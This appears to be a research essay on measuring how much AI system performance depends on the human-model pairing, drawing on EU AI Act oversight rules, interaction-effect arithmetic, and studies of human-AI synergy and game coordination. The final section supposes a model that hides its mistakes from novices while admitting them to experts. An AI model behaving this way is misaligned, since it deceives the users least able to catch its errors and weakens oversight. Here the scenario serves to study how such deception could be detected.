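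Even so, nobody has to test the pair. The provider must have the system assessed before putting it on the market. At that point it can't know who will oversee the system at each hospital, so it has to assume a typical overseer. The hospital must then choose someone competent, but Article 26 doesn't specify how to measure competence or whether it means knowledge of surgery, of scheduling or of this system. Even an experienced surgeon might not know which mistakes the system tends to make. The hospital could test this by planting such mistakes in practice schedules and counting how many the surgeon catches.

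The EU AI Act treats people's understanding of a system separately from their circumstances, whereas evaluations of vulnerable users tend to combine the two. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to identify, before first using a high-risk system, the groups it is likely to affect and the specific harms it could do to them. A patient's frailty belongs in that assessment, while Articles 14 and 26 cover the overseer's understanding of the system.

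These rules make sense if the causal thesis is true, because requiring competent overseers would have little point if they didn't affect the results. The rules don't depend on the constitutive thesis. When the hospital appoints an unqualified overseer, the hospital breaks the rules, but the system still meets the requirements it met on Friday.

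## How could one measure how much depends on the pairing?

Measuring how much depends on the pairing requires a crossed design, in which every person works with every model. Suppose the hospital tests its old and new overseers with planted mistakes, and the new one catches fewer. The new overseer may be weaker in general, or may just not know this system yet. To find out which, the hospital would have to test both people on a second system too.

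Each score is then the sum of five parts:

score = overall mean + model effect + person effect + interaction effect + noise

The model effect is how far a model's average score across all the people is above or below the overall mean. The person effect is how far a person's average score across all the models is above or below that mean. The interaction effect is the part of a pair's score that can't be predicted by adding the model and person effects to the overall mean. Noise is the variation in the same pair's score from one attempt to the next.

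### Two tables with the same overall mean

Suppose equal numbers of experts and novices use two models, A and B, and each pair gets a score out of 100. In the first case, the average scores are:

| | Experts | Novices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 85 | 65 | 75 |

The overall mean is 75. Using A adds 5 points and using B subtracts 5, while being an expert adds 10 and being a novice subtracts 10. Adding these effects to the mean gives every score exactly, so the interaction is zero. For example, A with experts scores 75 + 5 + 10 = 90. A scores 10 points higher than B with both experts and novices, so a buyer can choose it without knowing who will use it.

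In the second case, the scores are:

| | Experts | Novices | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90 | 60 | 75 |
| Model B | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Average | 85 | 65 | 75 |

Now both model effects are zero, so adding the averages predicts 85 for experts and 65 for novices with either model. Each of the four predictions is off by 5 points. The interaction is +5 for A with experts and for B with novices, and −5 for the other two pairs, so experts should use A and novices should use B.

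A single average for each model can't show this, because two interchangeable models would also average 75 each. The averages also depend on who is in the test, so the ranking can reverse even though neither model has changed. If 70% of the users are experts, A averages 81 and B 77. If only 30% are, A averages 69 and B 73.

We can express how much depends on the pairing as a share of the variation by squaring each effect and averaging the squares over the four cells. In the second table, this gives 100 for the people, 25 for the interaction and 0 for the models, so the pairing accounts for a fifth of the variation. In the first table, the models account for that fifth instead.

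Some interactions appear on one scale but not on another. If the scores in the first table are success rates, A raises the experts' odds of success from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25, but raises the novices' odds by a factor of only about 1.56. The table therefore shows an interaction in odds but not in percentage points. A reversal like the one in the second table is stronger evidence, because it remains under any change of scale that keeps higher scores higher.

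In chess, giving two engines a weak partner can reverse which one scores higher. In *Designing Skill-Compatible AI*, Hamade, McIlroy-Young and colleagues (2024) formed teams of a strong program and a weak one, with a coin toss before each move to decide which would play. The weak partner was Maia, which imitates people at about the 20th percentile of an online chess site. In ordinary chess, one of the researchers' engines scored 14% against Leela, a superhuman engine. When each had Maia as a partner, the same engine scored about 66%. It chose moves by working out what would happen if Maia played next, while Leela played as if it would make every move itself.

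Part of that advantage came from setting traps for the Maia on the other team, so the 66% overstates how much better the engine was as a partner. But being weak was not enough to make an engine a good partner, since Maia did badly when it took the strong partner's place.

### Interaction or noise?

If each pair makes only one attempt, we can't separate the interaction from the noise, because both are part of what remains after subtracting the other effects from the score. A's 60 with novices might come from one confusing task. Repeated attempts help because the noise varies between them and the interaction doesn't. Suppose single scores have a standard deviation of 10 points. With one attempt in each cell, the estimated interaction has a standard error of 5, as large as the interaction. With 16 attempts in each cell, the standard error falls to 1.25. Those attempts should come from several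 experts and several novices, because one expert's results with A tell us little about how other experts would do.

In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) ranked models separately for each of 115 people who had voted at least 25 times on Chatbot Arena. How closely these personal rankings matched the overall ranking depended on the method used. The average correlation was only 0.04 by one standard method but 0.43 by another. The paper concludes that many users have fundamentally different preferences.

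But the average user entered about 59 queries, spread over 20 models, so each model appeared roughly six times. Rankings based on so few votes would match the overall ranking poorly even if everybody had the same taste. Two methods also give suspiciously different answers from the same votes. A simple check would be to split each person's votes in half and see how well the ranking from one half predicts the ranking from the other.

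Larger groups give steadier results. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka et al., 2026) analysed about 89,000 votes on 52 models. Grouping the votes by language separated the models far more clearly than grouping them at random, so the differences between languages are probably not all noise. Grok-4 was in the top five overall but came last among voters using Afro-Asiatic languages, a family that includes Arabic and Hebrew. Even a real interaction between model and language might not support the relational accounts, because a model that writes poor Arabic does so for every reader of Arabic, however well they understand the model. The data also don't identify the voters, so nobody can check whether the same person would rank the models differently in another language.

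How much a more powerful model helps can also depend on the user's skill. For *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2024) recruited 300 professional translators and gave each of them one of thirteen models or none. Moving to a model trained with ten times as much computing power saved about 90 seconds per task for translators who had been slow without AI, and about 21 seconds for those who had been fast. Merali reports these savings as 21.1% and 4.9%, apparently dividing both by the same average time. Slow translators had more time to save, so the gap would be smaller as a share of each group's own time. More powerful models helped both groups, so the effect did not reverse with skill.

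Each translator used only one model. A trial like this can measure interactions between models and kinds of people, but not between models and individuals.

### Working alone and working with AI

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026), the most detailed attempt to separate what people and models contribute, has the same limitation. It analyses 11,008 answers from an existing dataset, ChatBench. The answers came from 667 people and covered 396 multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Participants first answered three questions alone, then nine more with a randomly assigned chatbot, either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B.

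Working alone, people were right 55.5% of the time, GPT-4o 71% and Llama 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that GPT-4o improved people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Llama by 16. The 32-point gap between the models shrank to roughly six points when people worked with them, so testing the models alone would greatly exaggerate how much the choice between them mattered to these users.

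To separate solo ability from joint ability, they gave each person i two numbers, θ and κ, and each question j two difficulties:

- Alone: log-odds of a right answer = θ_i − β_j
- With AI: log-odds of a right answer = κ_i − (β_j + γ_j)

Here β is how hard the question is for someone working alone, and γ is how much harder or easier it becomes with AI. A person whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of being right. Different people got the same questions in both phases, so it is possible to tell an able person from someone who got easy questions. Three solo answers give little information about any individual, so the method relies on patterns across the whole sample.

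The version with two abilities predicted held-out answers clearly better than a version with one. The correlation between solo and joint ability was 0.34, with a 95% interval from 0.15 to 0.54. Among participants who had answered six questions alone, it was 0.64. The two abilities therefore seem distinct, but how distinct is uncertain.

Riedl and Weidmann then looked for an explanation in theory of mind, the capacity to reason about what someone else knows and intends. They had GPT-4.1 rate each participant's messages to the chatbot from 0 to 5 for signs of it, such as explaining what the chatbot needed to know or pointing out a possible mistake. The ratings predicted participants' success with the AI better than they predicted their success working alone. The table gives the main estimates in log-odds, along with two others relevant to pairing.

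| Estimate | Value | 95% interval | Includes zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory of mind and success alone | 0.40 | −0.16 to 0.99 | Yes |
| Extra effect of theory of mind when working with AI | 0.65 | 0.02 to 1.26 | No |
| Benefit of AI for someone rated zero | −0.07 | −0.84 to 0.70 | Yes |
| Benefit of AI on questions it usually fails alone | 0.80 | 0.59 to 1.01 | No |
| Difference between the models in how their benefit varies with solo ability | 0.02 | −0.12 to 0.17 | Yes |

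The first interval includes zero but extends to 0.99, so theory of mind may well be related to solo performance too. The second barely excludes zero, and it includes zero under some of the alternative statistical assumptions the researchers tried. A narrower rating, limited to reasoning about what the AI knew or believed, gave a stronger extra effect of 1.53, with an interval from 0.48 to 2.57. That result is more convincing because the broader rating counted greetings like "hello" as a sign of theory of mind.

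Participants also got better replies on questions where their messages were rated higher than usual for them, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain. But GPT-4.1 rated both the messages and the replies, and a clear message might get a good reply whether or not its writer was thinking about what the chatbot knew. Riedl and Weidmann controlled for message length and several signs of message quality, but they don't claim to have shown that theory of mind causes the benefit.

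Even if it does, it would be a person effect, because someone who is good at working out what any chatbot knows should do better with all of them. The interaction between a particular person and a particular model would be an extra term in the equation, and Riedl and Weidmann say they can't identify it from their data because nobody used both models. Their closest evidence is in the last row of the table, which shows that neither model was noticeably better suited to people of high or low solo ability. There was therefore no sign of the reversal in the second invented table.

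Another of their results suggests that an interaction could come from differences in how readily people defer to an AI. They reanalysed a 2021 experiment in which 1,621 people answered questions alone or with fixed advice from an AI, and found that deference varied considerably. Someone who accepts every answer would score 95 with a model that is right 95% of the time and 60 with one that is right 60% of the time. Someone who ignores all advice and would get 75 alone would score 75 with both. The first person outscores the second with the accurate model but scores lower with the inaccurate one. This is an interaction of 8.75 points in each cell, and it does not depend on the models' aims.

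### Partners who have never met

Researchers who study cooperative games directly test how much agents' performance depends on the pairing. They often train agents by self-play, in which an agent practises with copies of itself. They then use cross-play, which pairs agents from separate training runs for the first time. A large drop in score from self-play to cross-play means that the agents learned to work with a particular partner more than they learned the task.

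A simple game from *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob, behind a wall, has to guess which. Alice can signal by switching on a light, but they haven't agreed on what the light means. A right guess earns both of them 10 points and a wrong one loses 10.

| | Bob thinks light means cat | Bob thinks light means dog |
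|---|---|---|
| Alice uses light for cat | +10 | −10 |
| Alice uses light for dog | −10 | +10 |

Every row and column averages zero, so all of the variation is interaction. Neither code is better on its own, so we can't say which Alice is the better player until we know who Bob is. Alice can also spend 5 points to remove the wall, which lets Bob see the animal and earns 5 overall with any sensible partner. This is less than the highest possible reward, but it no longer depends on the pairing.

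Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) found the same problem between agents and people in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. They used a version of the video game Overcooked, in which two cooks share a kitchen and earn points together for serving soup. Agents trained by playing with copies of themselves did very well with those copies and much worse with a program that imitated human players. In a ring-shaped kitchen, these agents played as if everyone would go round in one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the people gave way.

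The researchers also trained an agent to play with a simple imitation of a human player. In a test with 60 people, this agent scored higher than the self-play agents in three of the five kitchens and about the same as the best of them in the other two. Its advantage was smaller with real people than with the imitation, perhaps because real people learned to work around the self-play agents.

Language models from late 2025 also did badly with unfamiliar partners. In one of Hayler and colleagues' games, Gemini 3 Pro played Alice and acknowledged there was "no inherent reason" to prefer either code, but used the light for a cat anyway. GPT-5.2, as Bob, decided the light naturally meant a dog. Pairs of different models scored well below the 5 points that removing the wall would have guaranteed. When the researchers gave every model the same short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions, the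 models consistently removed the wall.

Newer models have nearly closed the gap in some games. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, by Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), models wrote programs to play a harder version of Overcooked, with up to two hours to test and revise them. In one kitchen, agents from ordinary self-play training averaged 145 with their usual partner and −81 with a partner from another training run. The corresponding scores for programs by Claude Fable 5.1 were 174 and 172. In another kitchen, GPT-6 Astra's programs still showed a gap, scoring 214 and 177. The improvement isn't due only to better models, since Hayler and colleagues' models had to write their programs in a single pass.

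The objective also affected the gap. When Chirra and colleagues asked for the highest possible score in self-play, rather than with strangers, more capable models produced programs with a larger gap because these models were better at exploiting private conventions.

One can also measure directly how much information about the partner matters. In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own and rely on one another's hints. Claude Fable 5.1's programs averaged 14.87 points with a bot that follows conventions used by human players. After the model was given a description of those conventions, its programs averaged 20.25, close to the 21.05 that the bot scores with a copy of itself. The goal was the same in both conditions, and only the model's information about its partner's conventions changed. Chirra and colleagues warn that results with bots are not evidence of safe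 or effective coordination with people.

In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026), 73 people played Overcooked with each of six agents in random order. The researchers compared the agents' average scores. These averages show which agent is the best partner for people in general. To find out whether the best partner varies from person to person, they would need each person to play many games with each agent. Nobody seems to have run a test like this with current language models.

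### What would count in favour of each account?

In a crossed test, someone who uses A first will bring habits from A to B. Randomizing the order balances this effect across the group but doesn't remove it. People also keep learning, so an interaction measured on the first day may be gone after a month. Simulated users don't have these problems and can repeat a task thousands of times, but the simulated patients in the medical trial were a poor guide to real ones.

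Although researchers can't assign expertise at random, they can assign knowledge of a particular system. Suppose they take a group of similar users, teach a random half where A tends to fail and the other half where B does, then have everyone work with both models on new tasks. The results might be:

| | Taught about A | Taught about B |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 85 | 75 |
| Model B | 75 | 85 |

The interaction is again 5 points, but this time general skill can't explain it. This result would support the version of the causal thesis that relational accounts depend on, in which the overseer's understanding of the particular system is what matters. If all four scores were close to 80, that understanding would matter little for these tasks, and developers could reasonably compare models by their averages. People might still differ greatly in general skill, but every user would have the same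 reason to choose one model over another.

Neither result would settle the constitutive thesis, because these scores measure how much a model helps, not what it is trying to do. Model A might score 90 with experts and 60 with novices because it tries equally hard for both but novices miss its mistakes, or because it hides its mistakes from people who are unlikely to notice them. To distinguish these cases, researchers would have to record what the model does before the person corrects anything, such as how often it admits a fault it has detected.

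If A admits such faults equally often to everyone, the model-level account gives the simpler description, because the model behaves the same way throughout and people differ in how well they use it. If A is open with experts and evasive with novices, a description of its behaviour has to mention the user, which would support a relational account more than any difference in scores could. A defender of the model-level account would then look for one rule that explains both kinds of behaviour, such as "admit only what this person would find out anyway". Researchers could test the rule on new users. If it predicted which faults the model would hide from each of them, the model would have the same aim in every pairing.
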